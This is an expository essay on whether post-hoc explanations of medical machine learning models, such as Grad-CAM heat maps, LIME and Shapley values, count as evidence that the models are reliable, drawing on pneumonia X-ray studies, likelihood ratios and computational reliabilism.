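# Whether Post-hoc Explanations of Machine Learning Models Are Evidence That the Models Are Reliable

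## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine learning model's behaviour, produced by a separate method after training. It can be a heat map over an X-ray, a list of the factors behind a risk score, or a few sentences of text. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI, and it is of particular interest in medicine because many models now used in hospitals work in ways nobody can follow. Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe a dispute over whether medicine needs such explanations. One side wants a post-hoc explanation for each individual decision, to increase trust and ensure accurate diagnoses, while the other holds that high accuracy is enough to justify belief in the outputs. This dispute raises the narrower question of whether an explanation, when a clinician does get one, is a reason to believe that the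 model is reliable.

A pneumonia classifier might take a chest X-ray and output a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above some threshold, the software flags the X-ray. Next to the number, the radiologist sees the X-ray with a coloured overlay, in which warm colours mark the areas that most affected the output. If the warm colours are on the lower right lung, where the radiologist can see a hazy opacity, what does the radiologist now have reason to believe?

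In *PneuNet*, Saranyaraj, Shrinaath and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as evidence that a model is reliable. They built a small network to detect pneumonia in children's X-rays, drew a heat map with a common method called Grad-CAM, and wrote that the model's apparent concentration on the lungs "adds credibility to its reliability". They also tested the network on 624 held-out X-rays from the same public dataset. It got 91% of them right, with 39 false alarms among 234 normal X-rays and 18 misses among 390 with pneumonia. The test is clearly evidence of how often the model is right, but it is much less clear that the heat map is.

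Heat maps can also highlight features that should not affect a diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Where one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, the token predicts pneumonia, and a pneumonia model can use it. A *shortcut* is a feature that, like this token, predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it.

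### Three claims about the model

*Reliability* here means how often a model's outputs are right, for a stated task, population and setting. These need to be stated because a model's measured performance can change with the patients it is tested on. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together and measured its AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone.

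The model probably does better on the mixture than on either hospital's films alone because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. A model that scores every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film will get most comparisons between the two hospitals right without detecting any pneumonia. Ranking films by hospital, without using the image, reached an AUC of 0.861. So for a radiologist at Mount Sinai who asks whether the model is reliable *for this population*, the relevant figure is 0.805, and the higher figure for the mixture is close to irrelevant.

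The radiologist may instead want to know whether *this one output* is right. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, 49% of the model's alarms at Mount Sinai were correct. In Indiana, where 1% of films showed pneumonia, 1.3% of its alarms were correct. These averages give only the odds that a particular alarm is correct. An explanation of the single output might help the radiologist judge it, even if it added nothing about the model as a whole. The hope is for *appropriate reliance*, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

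Another claim is that the model *will stay reliable in a new hospital*. The pooled model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied none of its training data. *External validation* is testing on patients from places or times outside the training data, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the data behind a test and the data a model receives in use. Performance does not always fall. The models that Zech and colleagues trained on a single hospital system did about as well in Indiana as in that system, although Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that the classical statistical guarantees cover only samples from the same distribution as the training data. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* still describes strong internal results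 as often failing to carry over.

A model's reliability doesn't determine whether its prediction for a particular patient is correct, because reliable models make some errors and poor models get some cases right. A heat map over the lungs might therefore support the claim that one prediction is correct without supporting the claim that the model is reliable, or the reverse.

### Terms for models and their explanations

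An *opaque model* is one where people cannot tell, by inspecting it, how it gets from input to output. The network behind the pneumonia results above had 6,963,081 parameters, and a radiologist could read all of them and still not know why a particular film scored high. A bedside score that adds one point for age and one for fast breathing is not opaque, and needs no separate method to explain it. A *clinical decision support system* is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. Saranyaraj and colleagues designed PneuNet for this role. When a film enters the hospital's image archive, PneuNet returns a label, a confidence score and the heat map laid over the image.

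That heat map is a *local explanation*, because it explains one output for one input. It is also a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. For images, the numbers are shown as colours and the attribution is usually called a *saliency map*. A list naming glucose and body mass index as the main drivers of one patient's risk score is also a local feature attribution. A *global explanation* covers a model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, for example by ranking the variables that most affect the risk scores of all the patients on a ward. Zech and colleagues explained their hospital-identifying network locally and, to some extent, globally. Maps of single films showed the metal token, and an average over a sample of films showed that the corners of the image contributed especially strongly.

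An explanation can be good in two different senses. Its *plausibility* is how well it fits what a human expert expects, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

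In radiology, models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. When a model does this, a heat map that highlights the drain is implausible but faithful, and very useful. A heat map that highlights the collapsed lung instead is plausible but unfaithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Gorkem Durak and colleagues, treats the plausible but unfaithful map as the more worrying failure, because radiologists can't distinguish it from a faithful one by looking at it.

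### Explaining an output and justifying it

Explaining an output means saying what caused it, whereas justifying it means giving grounds for thinking it true. Wrong outputs have explanations too. If a pneumonia score is high because of a metal token, citing the token explains the score correctly and completely, but gives no reason to think that the patient has pneumonia.

Medicine has long accepted justification without explanation. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the examples of aspirin and statins, which doctors used because of clinical trials, without understanding how they helped. *Data over dialogue* (2025) complains that work on explainable medical AI has concentrated on explanation and neglected justification. "Justification" also has a separate sense in ethics. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, ask whether patients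 can see that a decision fits their own values. A decision could fail that test even if the diagnosis behind it was certain.

The justification at issue is *epistemic warrant*, which is what makes a belief justified and not merely held. Imagine two radiologists who both believe that the same pneumonia model is reliable. One has checked it against two thousand of the hospital's own films, and the other has watched a polished demonstration. Only the first has much warrant for the belief. Philosophers disagree about where warrant comes from. According to computational reliabilism, which Durán (2025) defends in *Beyond transparency*, it comes from the reliability of the process that produced the output and doesn't require insight into the algorithm.

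Explanations may still be able to justify belief in a prediction. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that a clinician who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction may be able to judge whether the output is sensible, and can consider the explanation alongside the other facts of the case. If this works, the explanation becomes part of the grounds for belief. It can work only if the kind of explanation given is connected to whether the model is right.

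### When an explanation is evidence

Probability theory gives that connection a measure. An observation is *evidence* for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. For an explanation and the claim that a model is reliable, the measure is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(explanation | model is reliable) / P(explanation | model is not reliable)

By Bayes' theorem, seeing the explanation multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by this ratio. The odds rise if the ratio is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1, in which case the explanation is no evidence. A pneumonia heat map that highlights a metal token in the corner of the image probably has a ratio well below 1.

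The ratio depends on how often the same picture would have appeared had the model been bad, not on how convincing the picture looks. Suppose a program shaded the lungs on every chest X-ray, whatever model it came with. The pictures would be anatomically perfect, and radiologists might find them reassuring. But they would appear with probability 1 whether the model was good or bad, so the ratio would be 1.

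Bad models in practice can come fairly close to this. Zech and colleagues divided each film into a grid of 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Signs of the hospital were spread across most of each film rather than confined to a corner, presumably because of differences in equipment and image processing. A pneumonia model that relied on those signs could easily produce a heat map with much of its highlighting over the lungs.

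The ratio also depends on the claim. If the claim is that one output is right, the ratio compares right and wrong outputs of the same model, and anyone with the model and the labels could estimate it by counting. On its test set, PneuNet gave 567 right outputs and 57 wrong ones. They could draw heat maps for all 624 and count what share of the maps in each group fall on the lungs. If the shares are equal, a map that falls on the lungs does not help to spot PneuNet's mistakes. If the claim is that the model as a whole is reliable, the ratio compares different models, so estimating it would require a collection of good and bad ones.

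Both probabilities are conditional on what the radiologist already knows. If the radiologist already has the test results, the explanation has to distinguish good models from bad ones that have the same test results, which is harder than distinguishing good models from bad ones in general.

### The inference in three steps

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a model as an approximation of some phenomenon in the world, and an explanation as an approximation of the model. Comparing the explanation with the model tests the explanation's faithfulness, and comparing the model's outputs with the world tests the model's reliability. Oh and Jin write about scientists who hope to learn how the phenomenon itself works, and they argue that even perfect scores on both tests would not show them this. A radiologist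 wants only correct outputs. But a radiologist who argues from the heat map is trying to draw a conclusion about how the model relates to the world from something that describes only the model.

Getting there takes three steps.

1. From the explanation to the model: the heat map is warm over the lungs, so the output depended on the lungs.
2. From the model's features to its reliability: the output depends on the lungs, so the model is usually right about pneumonia.
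3. From reliability to this patient: the model is usually right about pneumonia, so it is right about this film.

An explanation supports conclusions about a model only if it is faithful to that model. With images, the reader also needs to know which feature in a highlighted region the model used. Cinà and colleagues observe that when a map highlights the region of a kidney, a clinician recognises a kidney there but cannot tell whether the model's output depended on the kidney or on something else in the region.

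Inferring a model's reliability from the features it uses requires a premise about medicine and statistics that no explanation contains. Sometimes the premise is easy to supply. Grote and colleagues discuss a classifier for wolves and huskies whose outputs depended on snow in the background, which is obviously a poor basis for telling the animals apart. They add that outside such textbook cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a given statistical relationship threatens a model's performance or supports it. A model may also use the right region of an image and still classify badly.

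A little algebra shows how these two steps limit the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a reliable model depends on the lungs, and *q* the probability that an unreliable one does. Let *a* be the probability of a lung-centred heat map when the model does depend on the lungs, and *b* the probability of one when it does not. If the map is connected with reliability only through the features that the model uses, then

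LR = [a·p + b·(1 − p)] / [a·q + b·(1 − q)]

The ratio is 1 when *a* equals *b*, because the map is then insensitive to what the model does. It is also 1 when *p* equals *q*, even for a perfectly faithful map, because good and bad models then depend on the lungs equally often. With invented but not absurd values of *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, a perfect map (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) gives a ratio of 1.8. If the map is somewhat unfaithful, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.16, which is barely above 1.

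Test results also require an inference from the model's reliability to this patient. If a model is right 91% of the time in some population, 91% is a fair estimate of its chance of being right about a member of that population about whom nothing else is known, but something else is always known. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two groups of X-rays apart without a single error. A patient on a ward belongs to both the hospital's population and the ward's, and the model may be right more often in one than in the other.

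## Test results and explanations as grounds for trusting a model

Other treatments besides aspirin and statins have worked without an explanation. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked, and paracetamol has relieved pain for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used medicine's record of such treatments to argue that medical AI may not need explanations either, because accuracy may well be enough. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, quote London's remark that the ability to intervene effectively often "precedes our ability to understand why interventions work". London adds that physicians frequently can't explain why they do things the way they do. Demanding explanations from software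 would hold it to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet.

Pierce and colleagues mostly accept this. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, and that causal explanations matter mainly for future patients, because care improves as medicine learns what causes disease. On this view, a radiologist could act on the output of an accurate pneumonia model without a heat map.

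However, the comparison with drugs supports using a model without an explanation only if the model has passed a trial like those for drugs, and gives much less support if it has only passed a test like PneuNet's. Before a drug reaches the market, large trials record what happens to the patients who take it. PneuNet's test on 624 X-rays recorded only how often the network agreed with the labels in a public dataset. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that better model performance doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

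Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues cite, point out that the mechanism of a drug such as aspirin also stays constant over time, while many opaque algorithms change as they receive new information. Old trials of aspirin therefore still apply to the drug in use today, whereas an old test of a model may have been done on a version the hospital no longer runs.

### Computational reliabilism

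In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the argument from track records a general form in their work on computer simulations. They built on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, and people can rely on it without knowing any optics. In their version, a belief is justified if a person holds it because of a result from a reliable computational process.

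Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that its being right most of the time justifies staff in believing that a dose is right. They also quote a probabilistic definition of reliability, under which the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose earlier results were good by luck.

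But the reliable system and the lucky one may have the same record so far. Computational reliabilism therefore depends on *reliability indicators*, which are signs that a system's good results are no accident. Durán and Formanek list four:

- verification and validation, which compare the computation with known solutions and its results with data from the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of some simplification in the model
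- the history of success and failure with the methods used
- the knowledge of the experts who build and judge the system

An AUC on held-out X-rays is validation in this sense.

*Beyond transparency*, by Durán, sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, fit with the concepts and knowledge of the relevant science, and acceptance or rejection by scientific and other communities. High accuracy is an indicator of only the first type. To show why more is needed, Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and measured an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had presumably found some real difference between the two sets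 of photos. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any accepted knowledge about them.

Durán thinks that explaining the network would not help to justify its outputs, because justifying an output by the features that produced it would be circular. An explanation might still give a reason to *reject* the outputs. If the main feature in the explanation were the curvature of the mouth, users would have good reason to doubt the network even if its test score were excellent, since nobody has good grounds for connecting mouths with crime. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanations could argue along these lines.

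### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma's main argument against relying on explanations is that the explanations themselves need justification. Suppose a physician can't follow an opaque model, A, that classifies skin lesions. A second algorithm, P, produces a heat map or decision tree that supposedly shows how A reached its result. The physician finds this picture appealing and believes it shows how A works. But P might ignore variables that matter to A, or group cases in a biased way, and the physician can't follow P any better than A. A third algorithm that explained P would need justification too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that explanations only move the problem of opacity from the model to the explanation method.

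The argument establishes that a heat map is not evidence of its own accuracy, but leaves open whether other evidence could support it. If tests can justify belief in the outputs of an opaque model, they can also justify belief in the outputs of an opaque explanation method. Researchers could build models that depend on known features and count how often P identifies those features. The regress would then end with a track record, as it does for the model under computational reliabilism.

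A reliabilist can therefore accept explanations from a well-tested method. But a hospital that wants to know how often a model is right can find out more directly by testing the model. To use explanations instead, it would need evidence both that they are faithful and that models with such explanations tend to be right.

Durán and Jongsma leave some role for explanations by including transparency, meaning procedures that make a model's inner workings interpretable to people, among their indicators of reliability. They call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, but say elsewhere in the article that more transparency is not always necessary. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, notice the conflict and think a reliabilist should drop the claim that transparency is necessary. This seems right, because a model that nobody can explain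 could still do well on every other indicator, including a trial that followed patients.

### Whether a validated model also needs an explanation

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two opposing views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output. On the *Explanation View*, the clinician is justified only if they get a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced the output. On the *Validation View*, it is enough that the model has passed validation to the standards for drugs and medical devices.

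On the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary for trusting a model, while on the Validation View, passing validation is sufficient. The views therefore conflict only over models that have passed validation but have no explanation. Neither view implies that an explanation can replace validation, so a supporter of the Explanation View could still refuse to use an untested model, however good its heat maps are.

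Holm defends the Explanation View against two objections. The first is that a heat map can highlight a kidney without showing what in that region mattered, and clinicians tend to fill the gap with whatever they would have looked for themselves. Holm replies that accompanying text can name the features. The second is that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations and don't give the actual reasons for the model's output. Holm replies that an explanation could simplify a model and still be useful, just as the ideal gas law simplifies the behaviour of gases and still helps people understand it. The comparison is fair, but scientists have checked the gas law against real gases many times. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standards of validated scientific models, but thinks it too early to assume that they never will.

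The positive case for the Explanation View comes from shared decision-making, the ideal that clinicians and patients deliberate together using shared information. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The clinician can tell the patient that the model is very accurate and can list the side effects, but can't say why the model ranks this treatment above the others. Holm argues that this is too little information for such a decision.

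Holm also concedes that adequate validation may justify the clinician in thinking that the model is right, and that in some cases this may be enough to defer to it. In Holm's view, explanations are required where shared decision-making applies. The argument is therefore mostly about what a patient needs in order to make an informed choice, and an explanation could meet that need without making it any more probable that the model is reliable. It might not meet the need either, because the patient presumably wants to know why removing both breasts would be better *for her*. A list of the inputs that raised the treatment's rank answers this only if those inputs also affect how well the treatment works.

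In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by an automated decision need a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. They say an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to find out what really moved the judge. In one of their examples, an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A post-hoc explanation would approximate how the algorithm combined Tom's data. Justifying the ranking would mean comparing Tom's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life with those of the other patients, and judging whether the resulting order is fair.

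They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't readily understand it. This doesn't establish whether a particular model is reliable. Moral reasoning may show that a queue ordered by expected benefit is fair, but only evidence about the algorithm's predictions can show that it predicts the benefit correctly.

Babic and colleagues also describe a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs by accepted criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Learning how this algorithm works would make people trust it less. The example shows, as intended, that understanding is not sufficient for trust. It also shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that a test would probably miss, because so few patients drive red sports cars that the fault would barely change the overall results.

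### Explanations and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi take trusting something to mean relying on it with little or no monitoring. A physician who trusts a model stops checking most of its outputs. This can be reasonable for a trained physician who has used the model many times and knows its patterns of error, but unreasonable for an enthusiast who checks just as little because the interface is pleasant and colleagues like it. On their account, explanations foster trust in a model only if they justify the belief that it is trustworthy *and* this belief leads the user to monitor it less.

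Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation doesn't represent how reliable an algorithm is, and that using one to check a suspicious output is itself a form of monitoring. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but the evidence for the improved model is its performance on new tests. Ferrario and Loi add that it would be a mistake to rate an explainable model with limited testing above an unexplained one that had succeeded on many more, and more diverse, cases.

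This last point is hard to dispute. The general argument is weaker, because it assumes that good tests are available. If plausible explanations are more common among reliable models than unreliable ones, then months of plausible explanations are some evidence of reliability and could justify somewhat less checking. Such evidence is of little use to a hospital with a large local test, but a hospital without any local test might have nothing better.

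Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about the pair formed by a model and its user. They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about a skin lesion. Overruling the model is risky because it is more accurate on average than physicians with the dermatologist's experience. But a heat map shows that the output depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores it. The heat map doesn't make the model more reliable, but it may make the pair more reliable, because the dermatologist has used it to catch the model's mistake. For the patient, the pair deserves trust partly because the dermatologist doesn't trust the model enough to follow it every time.

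As Ferrario and Loi say, whether physicians catch more mistakes in this way is an empirical question. They also suggest that explainability can serve as a proxy for the pair's reliability in the meantime, because large sets of test data on particular physicians and their models are hard to get. This argument is weak, because a lack of better evidence doesn't make the proxy a good one, and an explanation that misled physicians would make the pair less reliable.

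### What a test record leaves open

The Validation View and computational reliabilism both assume that a model with a good record will be right in the cases where clinicians use it. This assumption can be false for several reasons, even if the test was done honestly and competently.

High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, or 95%, but for only 30 of the 50 who have a particular condition, or 60%. Being right for the other 20 as well would raise its overall accuracy by only two percentage points, to 97%.

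Reporting results by subgroup solves this problem only for subgroups that someone thought to examine and that are large enough. If the model is right for 30 of 50 patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy there runs from about 46% to 72%, which is enough to show a problem. If it is right for 8 of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to show whether the model is reliable for that group. Hatherley also points out that a comparison between a model and human doctors may come out differently for the whole population, the local community and the patients with a given disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. If the doctors in the example are right for 90% of all patients but 80% of the subgroup, the model is more reliable overall but less reliable than the doctors for the subgroup. A rule of deferring to whoever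 is more reliable therefore gives no single answer until someone chooses the level.

*The meaning of an alarm depends on how common the disease is.* A model's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease that it clears. The probability that a flagged patient has the disease is

P(disease | alarm) = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

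If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then among 1,000 patients the expected results are:

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |
| Share of all outputs that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The model is equally accurate in both places, but its alarms are correct half the time in one and one time in twelve in the other because prevalence differs. This is the main reason the alarms from Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model were correct much more often at Mount Sinai than in Indiana. An explanation of one output contains no information about prevalence.

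*The label may not mean what the clinician thinks.* Pierce and colleagues give the example of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that many models are built to predict. A 2021 review by Van Acker and colleagues found 44 different definitions of the condition in these models. Most of the models were described as following a widely accepted international definition, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, which Pierce and colleagues describe as its most powerful predictor of patient outcomes. The phrase "during 12 hours" can mean each of twelve consecutive hours or a total over twelve hours. Two models could each be 90% accurate yet predict different conditions, and a doctor who didn't know which definition a model used wouldn't know how to respond to its alarm. An explanation of which inputs raised the risk score would not tell the doctor how the developers defined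 the label.

*The record may not carry over to another hospital.* Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, as a case of merely local reliability. It had some success in the United States, though Durán notes that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. Since the comparison was with clinicians' judgement and not patient outcomes, some of the mismatch may have come from differences in local practice rather than errors. A hospital would still want to know about the mismatch before installing the system.

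External validation addresses this problem directly, but only for the places and times that the test covers. Hatherley describes three ways the data can shift afterwards. A hospital may replace its health-record software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. The neighbourhood may become wealthier, and the new patients may have different diseases. Or a celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, after which many more people come in to ask about it. In each case the earlier test was sound, but its result no longer applies.

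Retraining the model on new data is the usual remedy, but it can also make the record out of date, even if the model improves. New data can lower a model's accuracy overall or for the subgroup it serves worst, and even the order of the training data can change the final model substantially. If two hospitals update their copies of a model separately, the copies may give different diagnoses for patients who are alike in every relevant respect. Hatherley also reports that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people working with a model, because they have learned when to rely on the old version, though their performance recovers as they learn the new one.

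Post-hoc explanations are of limited help here because, as Hatherley notes, existing methods explain the current version of a model and can't show how its reasoning differs from the previous version's. Explanations may still give a warning before enough patients have been followed up for a new test, for example by revealing a shortcut that will fail at the next hospital. Such a warning is a reason to run the new test, which would measure how much the model's performance had dropped.

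### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think that reliability should be judged for the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how the person interprets the computation's result. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Both rely on the same computation, but perhaps only one of them forms beliefs reliably.

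The robot also draws a map of radiation, but its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could draw a false and dangerous conclusion from a map of a contaminated laboratory. A test of the software alone would not detect this problem. A radiologist who takes a pneumonia score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of pneumonia could similarly misread the output of a well-tested model.

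Schmidt and Blatt's other criticism is that "most of the time" is too vague. They argue that the rate of true beliefs needed for reliability rises with the moral stakes, so a process might be reliable enough for one use and not for another. The idea that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified is controversial in philosophy. Durán and Jongsma could avoid relying on it, because they already separate being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it.

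Their own example is a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to treat an infected baby is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then the better choice if the probability of infection is above 10%. With the model in the table, an alarm would justify treatment at 10% prevalence, where half of the flagged babies are infected, but not at 1% prevalence, where about one in twelve is. The alarm wouldn't justify believing that the baby *is* infected in either case. Stakes matter to the decision even if they aren't part of the definition of reliability, so a clinician can't tell from a test score alone whether a model is good enough to use.

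Few users can assess all this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess the model together with the people who will use it. The certifiers would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and the steps they have taken against them. Such a list brings back some transparency without requiring an explanation of each output, because it is hard to know what errors to look for without basic information about how a system works.

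### Explanations as one indicator among several

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend computational reliabilism to include the user. In their version, a patient or a regulator is justified in accepting the joint prediction of a human and an AI system if and only if the interaction that produced it is reliable. One indicator of reliability is *complementarity*, in which the human and the AI together make fewer or less serious errors than either would alone. For example, a physician who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time achieve complementarity if together they are right 88% of the time.

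Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, and a physician who always defers to it will be perfectly reliable. A physician who is right 52% of the time and a model that is right 55% of the time could reach 58% together and still be nearly useless. Researchers can also establish complementarity only for past cases, once they know the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence to consider alongside external validation, subgroup analysis, stress tests for foreseeable shifts, well-calibrated statements of uncertainty, and monitoring after the model is in use.

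Durán and Jongsma's remarks on transparency suggest that explanations could be added to this list. This role is more modest and more defensible than their role in the Explanation View. A model could be reliable without explanations, and a good explanation would not make up for a failed external validation.

Computational reliabilism doesn't provide a way to weigh the indicators. Durán acknowledges that *Beyond transparency* leaves their order, weight and possible conflicts unsettled. Suppose one model has done well at five outside hospitals but has puzzling heat maps, and another has sensible heat maps but no outside tests. A hospital couldn't use computational reliabilism alone to decide which to prefer. The likelihood ratio gives at least a partial answer. It is probably high for success at five hospitals, because that success consists of correct answers about new patients. A sensible heat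 map is connected to reliability indirectly, and the strength of the connection depends first on what the colours measure.

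## How local explanations are calculated and what the numbers mean

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease from two findings, A and B. It gives a risk of 0.1 with neither finding, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.6 with both. A patient has both, and the clinician wants to know how much each finding contributed to the 0.6.

How much each finding contributed has no single answer because the findings interact. Adding A raises the risk by 0.2 if the patient doesn't have B, and by 0.4 if the patient does. The best-known explanation methods handle this interaction differently and can give different numbers for this patient, even though the model is fully known.

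### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. They write that a doctor can use this list to make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction.

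For an X-ray, LIME works like this:

1. Divide the image *x* into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the image by greying out random patches. Describe each variant *z* by a list *z′* with a 1 for every patch left alone and a 0 for every patch greyed out.
3. Run the opaque model *f* on each variant and record the score *f(z)*.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
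5. Find the linear model *g*, with only a few non-zero coefficients, that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A patch with a large positive coefficient is one whose removal tends to lower the score.

With two findings, there are only four variants. If removing one finding halves a variant's weight and removing both cuts it to a quarter, the best-fit coefficients are 0.33 for A and 0.23 for B. If all four variants have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20. The difference comes from σ, which the LIME user chooses, and no fact about the model makes one value of σ correct.

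The fit is also slightly off. In the first version, *g* gives this patient a risk of 0.58 instead of 0.6. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate and report this kind of error, and that a model may be so non-linear around an input that no linear explanation is faithful. They also say that greying out patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere in the image. Zech and colleagues found signs of the hospital across most of each X-ray, and these would probably be hard to show for the same reason.

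### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the model's output, and averages these credits over every possible order.

For the patient with both findings, A and B can be added in two orders. If A is added first, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding B then raises it to 0.6, so A contributes 0.2 and B contributes 0.3. If B is added first, B contributes 0.1 and A contributes 0.4. The average contributions are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, which sum to the total rise of 0.5.

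With more features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *F* is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* join before *i*. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually approximates the sum. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a weighted regression like LIME's with different weights.

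Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations that add up a number for each feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. All three conditions concern how the numbers relate to the model, so a model that is usually wrong can still have Shapley values that satisfy them.

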